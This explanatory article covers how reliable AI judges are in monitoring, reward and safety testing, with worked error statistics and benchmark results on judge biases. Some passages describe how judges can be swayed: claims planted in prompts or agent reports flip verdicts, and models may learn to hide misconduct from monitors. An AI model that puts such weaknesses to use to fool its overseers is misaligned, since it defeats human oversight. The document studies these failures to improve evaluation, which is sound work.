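# AI Judges in Monitoring, Training and Safety Testing: How Reliable They Are and What Their Errors Do

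## What is an AI judge, and where do developers use one?

An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's output. Language models are the text-producing programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The judge receives an output and a set of written criteria, called the rubric, and returns a score, a label or a preference. The output may be a one-line answer or a transcript, which is the full record of what an AI agent wrote, which tools it used and what they returned. Engineers also call the judge a grader, an autograder or an "LLM-as-a-judge". *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a testing tool from the research organisation RAND, treats a judge as a model plus a rubric. This is the right definition because changing either one creates a different judge, whose error rates have not yet been measured.

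Developers use AI judges to monitor live systems for misbehaviour, to produce the reward (the number that training pushes a model to increase), and to score the safety tests that inform release decisions. In each case the judge replaces a person who would otherwise have to read the material, and no person reads most of what it grades.

### One call from start to finish

A judge call is an ordinary request to a language model. Software pastes the material to be judged into a template, sends it to the model and searches the reply for a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes its templates and worked examples, one of which shows the whole process and how it can go wrong.

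In one example, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, judged two assistants' answers to an arithmetic question. The question was how much Benjamin spent on five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. Assistant A answered $115 and Assistant B answered $295. GPT-4's prompt contained the question, both answers and instructions to act as an impartial judge, consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and ignore the order and length of the answers. GPT-4 was also told to give a short explanation and then write A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. It correctly calculated the cost of each group of books as $100, $90 and $90, but gave the total as $295 instead of $280 and chose B. A program that reads this verdict records a win for Assistant B.

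GPT-4 reached the correct total, $280, when Zheng and colleagues gave it the problem on its own, but when they also showed it the two wrong answers, its total matched one of them. The program extracts only one letter from GPT-4's output, so it can't distinguish a B based on bad arithmetic from one based on good arithmetic.

Sometimes the judge's reply contains no readable letter. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 broke the required format in 2.5% of cases, Claude-v1 in 1.2% and GPT-4 in none. These rates are small, but developers still have to decide how the software handles such replies. If a monitor treats an unreadable verdict as "no problem found", the case goes through unchecked and there is no record that the judge failed.

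Software can also use the judge's probabilities instead of its written verdict. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) posed a multiple-choice question and took the probabilities that the judge assigned to "(A)" and "(B)" as its next words. Dividing each probability by the sum of the two gives a graded label. If the judge puts 0.30 on A and 0.10 on B, the label is 75% for A, which records the judge's uncertainty in a way that a single letter would not. When the judge was asked to reason in writing first, it usually stated its choice in the reasoning, and the probabilities then jumped to nearly 0 or 1, so most of this information was lost. Bai and colleagues therefore limited those labels to between 40% and 60%. Without that limit, the models they trained drifted towards extreme responses.

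### Variants of the judge

The bookshop call asked the judge to choose between two answers, which is called pairwise comparison. A developer can instead show the judge one answer and ask for a score, say from 1 to 10. Comparison picks up small differences that a score can miss, and Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than preferences when a developer changes the judge model. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so 6 models make 15 pairs per question and 21 models make 210. A judge comparing two answers may also prefer whichever comes first, which can't happen when it scores a single answer. A monitor rarely has a choice between the two methods, because it has only one transcript to judge.

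Either form can include a reference answer. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt. This fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it solved the problem in a separate call and that solution was pasted into the grading prompt as the reference answer. Twenty trials is a tiny sample, though the direction of the effect fits the bookshop case. The method also requires a question with a definite answer, and often nobody can write one down in advance for "did this agent mislead its user?"

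Developers also choose what type of grader to use. A prompted judge is a general-purpose model made into a judge only by its instructions, so a developer can change the criteria by editing those instructions. Other graders are trained on examples of graded text. *FairJudge* (2026) lists several language models trained this way, including JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus, though Prometheus still takes an explicit rubric. A trained classifier gives a label or a probability for one fixed question, such as whether a request is dangerous, usually at low cost and without an explanation. A reward model returns only a single number for how good a response is. To compare reward models with pairwise judges, *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for testing judges, had each reward model score the two responses separately and counted the higher score as the preference.

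Developers often train one of these graders on the verdicts of another, so the types aren't fully separate in practice. A reward model trained on a judge's preferences can inherit the judge's mistakes without the written reasoning that might have helped a reader spot them.

### Counting a judge's errors

To measure how good an AI judge is, people usually compare its verdicts with human labels, which are the verdicts of qualified people on the same material. Suppose people carefully read 1,000 transcripts and find 20 that contain real misbehaviour, and an AI judge then grades the same 1,000. The numbers below are invented but plausible.

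| Human label | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Truly bad | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Acceptable | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the true share of bad cases among everything the judge sees, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of bad cases that the judge flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable cases that it wrongly flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actually bad. It is much lower than sensitivity here, at 18 of 67, or about 27%, so almost three in four flags are false alarms.

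Nothing is wrong with the arithmetic. Acceptable transcripts outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate on the large group produces more flags than a high success rate on the small one. With base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*,

precision = *s·b* / (*s·b* + *f·*(1 − *b*)).

If 20% of the transcripts in a batch are bad, the same judge's precision rises to about 82%. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate. Accuracy is a worse guide. This judge is right on 949 of the original 1,000 transcripts, but a judge that passed every transcript without reading it would be right on 980.

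Errors can also be divided into noise and bias. The 49 false alarms are noise if they are unrelated to any feature of the acceptable transcripts. Suppose instead that 40 of them fall on the 100 acceptable transcripts in which an agent handled a password with full permission. The overall false-positive rate is still 5%, but it is 40% for password work and about 1% for everything else. This is bias, because the errors depend on a feature of the transcripts. Noise makes a comparison between two models less precise but seldom reverses it, given enough transcripts. Bias can reverse the comparison however many transcripts the judge grades, because a model that handles more passwords will look more dangerous.

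Running the judge again does not expose bias either. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that a judge which always favoured the first of two answers would agree with itself perfectly.

### Why judges replaced older methods

Before AI judges, developers had two main ways to grade open-ended text. One was to use automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. These metrics work tolerably well for translation and summarising, but a request for a travel blog post has no single reference. Shared words are also a crude guide to meaning, since "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" have nearly every word in common. The other method was to pay people to read the outputs, which is slow and expensive, and they have to start again whenever the question changes.

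Developers adopted AI judges largely because they are cheap. The 21 models that Norman and colleagues tested had list prices in April 2026 of $0.15 to $5.00 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so feeding a judge 1,000 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each costs $1.50 to $50. Dev and colleagues describe simple rubric-based graders as "orders of magnitude faster and cheaper" than non-expert human graders. Norman and colleagues call judging by language model the dominant way to evaluate language models, and point to hundreds of documented production systems that use it.

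Developers used AI judges in training before such judges became standard in evaluation. In December 2022, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without collecting human labels of harm. They wrote 16 principles, had a model generate pairs of responses to provocative prompts, and asked a language model which response better fitted a principle drawn at random. This produced 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons, which they mixed with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. They trained a reward model on the mixture and used its scores as the reward in training the assistant. The human judgement about harm came almost entirely from the principles and a handful of worked examples.

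Six months later, Zheng and colleagues argued for using AI judges in evaluation. They built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, collected about 3,000 votes on the answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students, and had GPT-4 judge the same answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. That result did much to make AI judges respectable, but it concerned the helpfulness of chat answers, and Zheng and colleagues stated that their study largely neglected safety. They expected the method to work for safety with a changed prompt, but that has to be tested separately.

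### Monitoring, reward and safety tests

The judge in the table is used for all three jobs. Its error rates are the same in each, but who acts on its verdicts differs from job to job, and so does the time it takes to discover a mistake.

**Monitoring.** A monitor is a judge, or a chain of judges, that reviews the activity of a running system and raises alerts. One current example is the layered monitor OpenAI described in October 2026. Its high-priority security alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*. A human responder then opens the case. If all 67 flags in the table reached people, 49 would waste a responder's time, and the responder would usually discover this by reading the transcript.

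The two misses are harder to catch, because nobody has a reason to open a transcript that raised no alert. OpenAI randomly selects 5% of the activity that passes its initial screen for further review. At that rate, there is about a one in ten chance that at least one of the two missed transcripts would be reviewed. A miss that isn't reviewed stays hidden until the damage shows up somewhere else.

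**Reward.** When a judge's verdicts are used as a reward, the training algorithm, rather than a person, acts on each one. It adjusts the policy model (the model in training) to make low-scoring behaviour less likely. *FairJudge* describes judging by language model as a practical method for both evaluating models and aligning them with preferences. One current form is rubric-based reward, in which a judge marks each answer against written criteria and software turns the marks into a number. If each flag in the table lowers the reward, 49 of the 67 penalties fall on acceptable behaviour. If most of those 49 involve passwords, the policy model can learn to avoid legitimate password work or to avoid mentioning it.

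Such a mistake usually goes unnoticed until somebody examines the trained model, and by then it is part of the model's behaviour. In a mild case, models that Bai and colleagues trained too long against their AI-derived reward became overly harsh with people who sent harmful prompts, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. The developer has to change the reward and train again to fix this kind of error, whereas a mistaken alert can be deleted. OpenAI deliberately keeps some verdicts out of the reward. According to NDTV Profit, when a misalignment monitor flags a training sample, the sample keeps its original reward, so that the model has less incentive to hide misconduct.

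**Safety tests.** A safety test combines the judge's individual verdicts into a percentage. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed sets of tasks with defined criteria, which the company tracks from one model to the next. Its system cards for GPT-6.2 (the safety documents that accompany a model) cover, among other things, whether agents bypass explicit denials and whether models conceal obstacles from users. When a language model applies criteria like these, its errors affect the reported rate. The judge in the table would report misbehaviour in 6.7% of transcripts when the true rate is 2%.

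Reviewers and executives act on that number, and they may never see a transcript. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outside customers (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). Suppose a developer sets a release threshold of 5%, meaning that a model can be released only if its measured misbehaviour rate is 5% or lower. The model in the table fails, although its true rate is well below 5%. A judge can also cause the opposite mistake. If it never raises a false alarm but catches only half of the bad cases, a model with a true rate of 8% gets a measured rate of 4% and passes.

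Complaints, production monitoring or an incident may reveal that second error weeks or months after release. The first may never be discovered, because an unreleased model has no record of customer use that could contradict the test.

Developers can also use one verdict for more than one purpose. OpenAI tracks misalignment flags during training and uses them when deciding whether to continue or modify a run. False positives at a rate that responders would tolerate as a nuisance can therefore become evidence about whether a model is safe to keep training.

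## How often are AI judges right, and how is that measured?

The simplest measure of a judge is raw agreement, also called exact match, which is the share of cases on which its verdict matches the human label. A judge can score well without examining the cases. If 5% of a batch of transcripts are labeled unsafe, a judge that calls every transcript safe agrees with the human labels 95% of the time but catches none of the unsafe ones.

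Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each assigned its labels at random but at the same rates as before. It is calculated by multiplying the two raters' rates for each label and adding the products. The all-safe judge uses "safe" 100% of the time and the human raters use it 95% of the time, so the products are 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 for "safe" and 0 × 0.05 = 0 for "unsafe". Chance agreement is therefore 0.95, the same as observed agreement, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 0. A judge that matched every human label would have a kappa of 1.

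The judge in the earlier table caught 18 of the 20 bad transcripts, but it was right less often than a judge that passes everything. Kappa correctly ranks the first judge higher, at 0.40 compared with 0.

Kappa also has weaknesses. A judge that caught only 5 of the 20 bad transcripts and raised no false alarms would have the same kappa as the original judge, 0.40, but would be a far worse monitor. Kappa also depends on the base rate. If 20% of the transcripts were bad, the original judge's kappa would be 0.82, even with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate. A developer therefore needs to know the sensitivity and false-positive rate as well as kappa. Researchers commonly call a kappa between about 0.6 and 0.8 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect", but these labels don't show whether a judge is good enough to decide a release.

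### 21 judges on three benchmarks

In June 2026, Norman and colleagues published what they call the largest systematic evaluation of AI judges. They ran 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons labelled by human preference, JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a better and a worse response.

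On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was between 33.8 and 41.3 points below its exact-match rate. The best judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human label 84.9% of the time and had a kappa of 0.511.

Chance explains only about half of the fall from 84.9% agreement to a kappa of 0.511. Norman and colleagues leave out comparisons that people called ties when they calculate exact match, but they seem to include them when they calculate kappa. They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, because there are three labels (A, B and tie). On that baseline, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77, while a kappa of 0.511 implies that the judge agreed with people about 67% of the time with ties included. Including ties therefore lowers the figure from 85 to 67, and correcting for chance lowers it to 51. The warning still holds, since 85% agreement on MT-Bench is much less impressive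 than it sounds, but a large part of the problem is that judges and people disagree about when two answers are equally good.

RewardBench has no ties, and chance agreement there is about one half, so the formula for kappa makes the gap between exact match and kappa roughly equal to the judge's error rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right on 94.0% of pairs, an error rate of 6.0%, and its kappa was 6.2 points below its exact match score. The gap on this benchmark therefore isn't a separate defect in the judge.

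Norman and colleagues had to shuffle the responses within each RewardBench pair to get a usable kappa. The standard layout puts the better response first, so the correct label is always "A". Chance agreement then equals observed agreement, so kappa is zero for every judge. A safety team would have the same problem if it tested its judge only on transcripts that people had labelled safe.

The ranking of the judges depends heavily on the benchmark. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and close to last on JudgeBench, a fall of 14 places according to the study's abstract and 15 according to its tables. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between benchmarks. Some of this movement means little, because all 21 kappas on MT-Bench fall between 0.376 and 0.511, and a difference of less than 0.01 can change a judge's rank. On JudgeBench they range from 0.271 to 0.875. Across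 three generations of OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4), kappa rose from 0.309 to 0.487 to 0.606 on JudgeBench, but only from 0.451 to 0.457 on MT-Bench. A developer who chose a judge by its MT-Bench score could easily pick one that is poor at spotting wrong answers.

These figures may understate how accurate some of the judges are, because Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted the built-in reasoning of seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, to keep the comparison even. That probably matters most on JudgeBench, where the judge has to work out which answer is right.

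### Consistency and correctness

Repeatability is easy to measure because it needs no human labels, but a judge that repeats its verdicts can still be unreliable. Norman and colleagues gave judges the same comparisons three to five times. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with a test–retest score of 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts in every run. It also had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges, changing its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.289. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a test–retest score of 0.988 but changed its verdict on 12% of MT-Bench pairs after the swap.

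High repeatability is unsurprising in these tests because the researchers set every judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. At that setting a model picks its most probable next word each time, so a judge that makes a mistake usually repeats it. Earlier studies that Norman and colleagues cite found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. A developer can therefore make a judge more consistent by lowering its temperature, without making it any better at telling good answers from bad.

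The problem also arises when judges score answers instead of comparing two. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a test of two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two judges running on local hardware with nine people who rated the same 300 responses. The people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, where 1 means two raters' scores rise and fall together perfectly. Disagreement among the people is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap between them and the judges.

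Norman and colleagues recommend that developers report kappa, swap the order of the answers, repeat each judgment at least three times, and test on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. They also suggest checking specifically for position bias whenever the test–retest score is above 0.95, which would catch a judge like Qwen 3 8B. It wouldn't show how a judge performs with a developer's own rubric, because all 21 judges used a single comparison template. Measuring that requires people to label some of the material the judge will grade.

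### Accuracy depends on the task

Judges do best when they are given the correct answer. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, GPT-5 received the official answer and only had to decide whether a model's answer matched it. GPT-5 agreed with simple software rules on 99.31% of the 70,431 runs that the rules could also grade. But the rules could extract a final answer from only 74% of the runs on these questions, so the comparison leaves out many of the untidy outputs that made a judge necessary.

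An official answer helps a judge less when the response is long. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with people's verdicts, and the two agreed 88.3% of the time. Almost all the judge's errors were on the strict side. In 10.8% of cases it rejected an answer that people accepted, often because the answer was right but not specific enough, and in only 0.9% it accepted one that people rejected. People found 72% of the answers correct and the judge found 62% correct, so despite the 88% agreement, a developer using this judge would have seen a score ten points too low.

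Judging is harder when the judge couldn't have answered the question itself. *JudgeBench*, which was built around this idea, uses difficult questions with known answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o answered each question several times. The benchmark kept only the questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Both answers came from the same model, so a judge couldn't rely on differences in style. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and was marked wrong if it contradicted itself. As a judge, GPT-4o did only slightly better than random guessing.

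In tests by Norman and colleagues, the newer models Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right answer in 95.6% and 96.4% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4o. But the pairs were selected because GPT-4o found them hard, and they are much easier to judge for a model that can solve most of the problems. Testing a 2026 judge in the same way would require questions that the 2026 model sometimes gets wrong. This matters for safety work because a developer may need a judge to check a model that is newer and more capable than the judge.

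In code review, judges often find faults that aren't there. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct program and one buggy program. The models had to decide from the task description whether the code did what it should, without running it. When GPT-4o could answer only yes or no, it wrongly rejected 26% of correct programs in one collection of tasks, HumanEval, and 36% in another, MBPP. When the prompt also asked it to explain each rejection and fix the code, these false-positive rates rose to 73% and 88%. (The study calls them false-negative rates, because it treats correct code as the positive case.)

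With the longer prompt, GPT-4o accepted almost no buggy MBPP programs, down from 19 with the short one, but it rejected 451 correct programs, up from 184. Half of the programs were correct and half were buggy, so kappa fell from about 0.60 to about 0.12. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed much less, rejecting 59% of correct MBPP programs with the short prompt and 62% with the long one. Mistral Small became more lenient on MBPP when it had to explain its verdict, and stricter when it also had to supply a fix.

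Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons the models gave for rejecting correct code. In 48% of 4,190 cases the stated reason was faulty logic, often without an example of an input on which the program would fail. In another 14% it was a requirement that wasn't in the description. They propose running both the original program and the model's "fix" against tests, which is sensible for code but has no obvious equivalent for a question such as whether an agent misled its user. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the exact rates may be out of date. A developer who asks a safety judge to list and explain every problem should still check whether that request produces more false alarms.

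The accuracy of AI judges can vary widely within one field, such as medicine. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) screened 11,727 publications and found 49 studies that used AI judges. Agreement with human experts was 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 for partly structured assessments, and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. These ranges combine different statistics, so the gaps between them are only a rough guide. The pattern is plausible, though, because it is easier to check whether a summary contains every item on a list than whether a diagnosis makes sense.

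The evidence behind those numbers is thin. Thirteen of the 49 studies used no human experts to check the judge, and the others typically used about three. Thirty-six of the 49 didn't test the judge for bias. Li and colleagues propose MedJUDGE, a framework that covers validity, safety and accountability and divides uses of a judge into three tiers of clinical risk. The framework is conceptual, so it doesn't yet show that judges which satisfy it make fewer dangerous mistakes.

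### Human raters disagree too

In response to many of these figures, defenders of AI judges make the fair point that people disagree with one another, so nobody should expect a judge to match every human label. By their standard, a judge is good enough if it agrees with a person about as often as another person would.

In some medical tests, AI judges agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. Li and colleagues report agreement scores of 0.572 to 0.706 between models and physicians on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations graded by 262 physicians. The scores between physicians were 0.569 to 0.730. On MedHELM, another medical test, a panel of AI judges had an agreement score of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. If a developer measures a judge against a single physician's label in cases like these, much of the apparent error may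 come from the physician.

Other comparisons are less favourable. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) had two of its authors check a GPT-4o judge that was given both the correct and an incorrect answer to each question. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six people check a judge of undesirable AI behaviour, and *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had five experts check judges of scientific reasoning. The table compares their results with those for the legal judge.

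| Study | Agreement, judge and people | Kappa, judge and people | Kappa, people with one another |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 86.7% | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (whether an answer relied on memory) | 89% | 0.77 | 0.62–0.88 |
| *Beyond Case Law* | 88.3% | 0.74 (calculated from its verdict counts) | 0.88 |
| *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* | 86.0% and 90.2% | 0.73 and 0.81 | 0.92 |

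The judges have similar scores in all four studies, but how often people agree with one another varies. In the first two, the judge did about as well as another person would have. *EUDAIMONIA* has only 90 comparisons between people, so a kappa gap of 0.05 is too small to mean much. In the last two, people with an answer key agreed with one another clearly more often than the judge agreed with them. A developer who claims that humans disagree too therefore has to check this for each task, by having at least two people label the same cases.

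*Judge's Verdict* (2025) tests whether AI judges agree with people about as much as people agree with one another. The people had an average kappa of 0.801 with one another, and a judge counted as human-like if its average kappa with them was within one standard deviation of that figure. The judges that passed scored between 0.781 and 0.816. Because the range had an upper limit, a judge could also fail by agreeing with people too much.

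An AI judge's accuracy can also depend on who wrote the material it grades. *BenGER* (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to grade solutions to German legal problems. The highest and lowest marks that human reviewers gave the same solution differed by 23.9 points on average, and the judge's marks fell within this spread. The study then tested whether the judge could replace a randomly chosen reviewer, using one expert's marks as the reference. The judge passed this test on solutions written by people but failed it on solutions written by language models. AI judges mostly grade text written by models, so a developer who checks a judge on human writing may be testing it on easier material.

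Even a judge that passes such a test can do damage that a human rater wouldn't. When ten people share the grading, their individual quirks partly cancel out, but a single judge applies the same quirk to every transcript, as the legal judge did when it marked answers down for being too brief. People and judges may also miss the same thing. Li and colleagues warn of this problem, which they call "shared ignorance", where the judge and the medical system it grades come from the same model family, since neither may recognise an error that both tend to make. In agreement statistics, shared ignorance looks the same as accuracy.

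### When a rubric allows more than one verdict

Human raters can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose the rubric asks whether an agent misled its user, and the agent reported that "the tests pass" after running only the quick tests. One careful reader could call this misleading and another an acceptable summary. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases like this, where a rater could consider more than one verdict reasonable.

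The usual way of checking a judge hides the fact that some cases have more than one defensible verdict. Each rater has to pick one verdict, and the researcher combines the choices into a single correct label, often by majority vote. The judge is then marked wrong whenever it picks another defensible verdict. An invented example shows how this can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. Of 100 transcripts, 60 are clear and 40 are borderline, and the human raters label all 40 borderline cases "not misleading". Judge X makes 6 mistakes on the clear cases but labels the borderline ones as the raters did, so it gets 94% agreement. Judge Y makes no mistakes on the clear cases but calls 20 of the borderline ones misleading, so it gets 80%. The developer picks judge X, although only X made real mistakes.

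Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to mark every verdict they consider reasonable. In the example, both judges would then get full credit on the borderline cases, and Y would beat X by 100% to 94%. Across 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models, they found that the judge chosen with the standard method sometimes performed worse than the one chosen with theirs, by as much as 31% on their own measure of performance.

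The method helps a developer choose a judge, but the measured rate still depends on how that judge labels the borderline cases. If 10 of the 60 clear transcripts are misleading, judge Y's labels give a rate of 30%, while the human raters' forced choices give 10%. Any figure from 10% to 50% would be defensible under this rubric. Before a developer compares the rate with a release threshold, somebody has to decide whether "the tests pass" counts as misleading when the agent ran only some of them, and write that decision into the rubric.

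## Which features of an answer or a prompt mislead a judge?

An AI judge's verdict can depend on features unrelated to an answer's quality, such as the order of the answers, their formatting, or a remark in the prompt about what other people think. Researchers measure such a bias by changing only that feature and counting how many verdicts change.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 18 judges for 12 biases. They group the biases by source: the surface of the answer (length, citations, formatting, confidence, flattery, emotional tone and concrete detail), the context around it, the order of the answers, and cues about gender or race. They started with pairs of answers in which people had picked the better one. For the surface biases, a language model rewrote each pair so that the worse answer gained the misleading feature and the better one lost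 it. A second model then discarded pairs in which the rewrite had changed which answer was better. Two people checked 100 of the remaining pairs and found that the answer originally picked was still better in 97.

The benchmark's main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. The table gives this error rate for four of the judges.

| Misleading feature | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini |
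|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Worse answer is longer | 66.0% | 11.2% | 22.5% | 30.5% |
| Worse answer comes first | 52.8% | 9.6% | 7.9% | 9.1% |
| Worse answer has attractive formatting | 41.1% | 22.1% | 17.6% | 13.7% |
| Worse answer sounds more confident | 35.3% | 5.9% | 11.6% | 10.3% |
| Worse answer cites an authority | 28.2% | 3.1% | 10.6% | 5.6% |
| Prompt claims a majority prefers the worse answer | 43.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 8.8% |
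| Better answer mentions the writer's race | 21.7% | 12.7% | 13.7% | 25.5% |
| All 12 biases | 35.2% | 10.2% | 11.8% | 12.3% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo belongs to the generation of judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023, so its column gives a rough idea of how large the effects were then. Most have since shrunk by more than half. The effect of race cues hasn't clearly shrunk, but that result is hard to interpret because the test puts a phrase such as "I am black" in front of the better answer, and a judge might reasonably mark an AI assistant down for saying that.

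The rates for the newer judges probably overstate their bias. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong on 384 pairs and from wrong to right on 291, a net loss of 93 correct verdicts out of 4,504, or about 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 1,087 and gained 118, a net loss of 21.5 points. Many of Claude's changes therefore look like inconsistency on close pairs. The newest judges in the study date from 2025.

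### Order of presentation

Norman and colleagues measured order bias as the gap between 50% and the first answer's win rate, counted over both orders. On MT-Bench, it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, so one position won about 69% of the time with Qwen. Leaving ties aside, a gap that wide means that swapping the answers changed the verdict on at least 38% of pairs, so these scores understate how many verdicts change. They had predicted that all three of their judges built for step-by-step reasoning would stay below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038.

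Early studies mostly found that judges favoured the first answer, but some recent judges strongly favour the second. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared judges on pairs of summaries. Order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second on 794 of these and whichever came first on just one. GPT-4o-mini also leaned heavily towards the second summary, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only a slight preference. The benchmark by Zhou and colleagues can't detect a bias towards the second answer. It moves the better answer from first place to second and counts only the correct verdicts lost, whereas a judge with this bias would gain correct verdicts.

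The order of the answers still strongly affects verdicts when quality is a matter of taste or the answers are long. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges compare responses containing advertisements. When the order was swapped, 31.4% of verdicts on average failed to change as they should, and even the best judge failed on 24.4%. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset, and GPT-4o-mini did so on 78.7% in another, so developers can't assume that a newer model has solved the problem.

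One likely reason for the wide range is that some pairs are closer than others. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) used texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were for students to understand, so the gap between any two texts was known. Judges contradicted themselves mostly on texts of similar difficulty. A judge's overall inconsistency was also a poor predictor of how well it ranked the texts, although according to the study this doesn't make order bias harmless. When two models are almost equally good, most pairs of their answers may be close enough for order to decide the winner.

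### Length, formatting and tone

The measured size of length bias depends on the test. Zhou and colleagues made the worse answer longer and found error rates of 11% to 31% in the three newer judges in the table. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between verdicts and differences in length and found only a small bias. They didn't rewrite answers to make the worse one longer, so both results can be right.

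The usual explanation is that people tend to prefer longer answers, and models learn this preference from human ratings. But a longer answer often contains more information, so a judge that prefers it may be responding to the content. When the extra words add nothing, the preference can disappear or reverse, as in the safety experiments described below.

Attractive formatting, such as headings and bold text, caused more errors than any other feature for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhou and colleagues suggest that judges acquire such preferences during pretraining, but they don't test this. Formatting is hard to separate from quality. In one pair that the filter discarded, a rewrite meant only to improve a reply's appearance had turned it into a useful guide to debating. The human checkers found that the original ranking still held in 14 of 16 formatting pairs, the lowest share for any surface bias.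 Some of the errors the benchmark counts may therefore be correct verdicts.

Tone now has less effect on strong general-purpose judges, but it still sways some smaller models trained specifically for judging. When the worse answer was worded confidently, Prometheus-7B reversed 68.4% of its correct verdicts, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 5.9%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that current training methods encourage specialist judges to rely on surface features.

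### Authority and majority opinion

A fake citation in an answer has little effect on the strongest judges, but a claim in the prompt about which answer is better misleads them more often. In the majority test, the answers are unchanged, but the prompt includes a claim that, for example, 90% of people prefer the worse one. This overturned 19.5% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, whereas a fake citation in the worse answer overturned 3.1%.

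*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) examined which claims most influence judges that inspect an AI agent's work. Stating that a particular failure was present moved verdicts far more than asking the judge to check for it. Claims credited to a domain expert had the largest effect, and those credited to an earlier AI judge had the smallest, though it was still substantial. On four of five datasets, false claims of failure turned more correct verdicts into wrong ones than false claims of success did. The exception was SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software repair tasks.

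The claim's effect also depended on where it appeared. It was strongest in the judge's instructions or in a final message to the judge, and about half as strong when the researchers inserted it into the transcript as something the agent had written. An agent's report that its task succeeded could therefore influence the judge. People can also deliberately exploit such weaknesses to get a better verdict.

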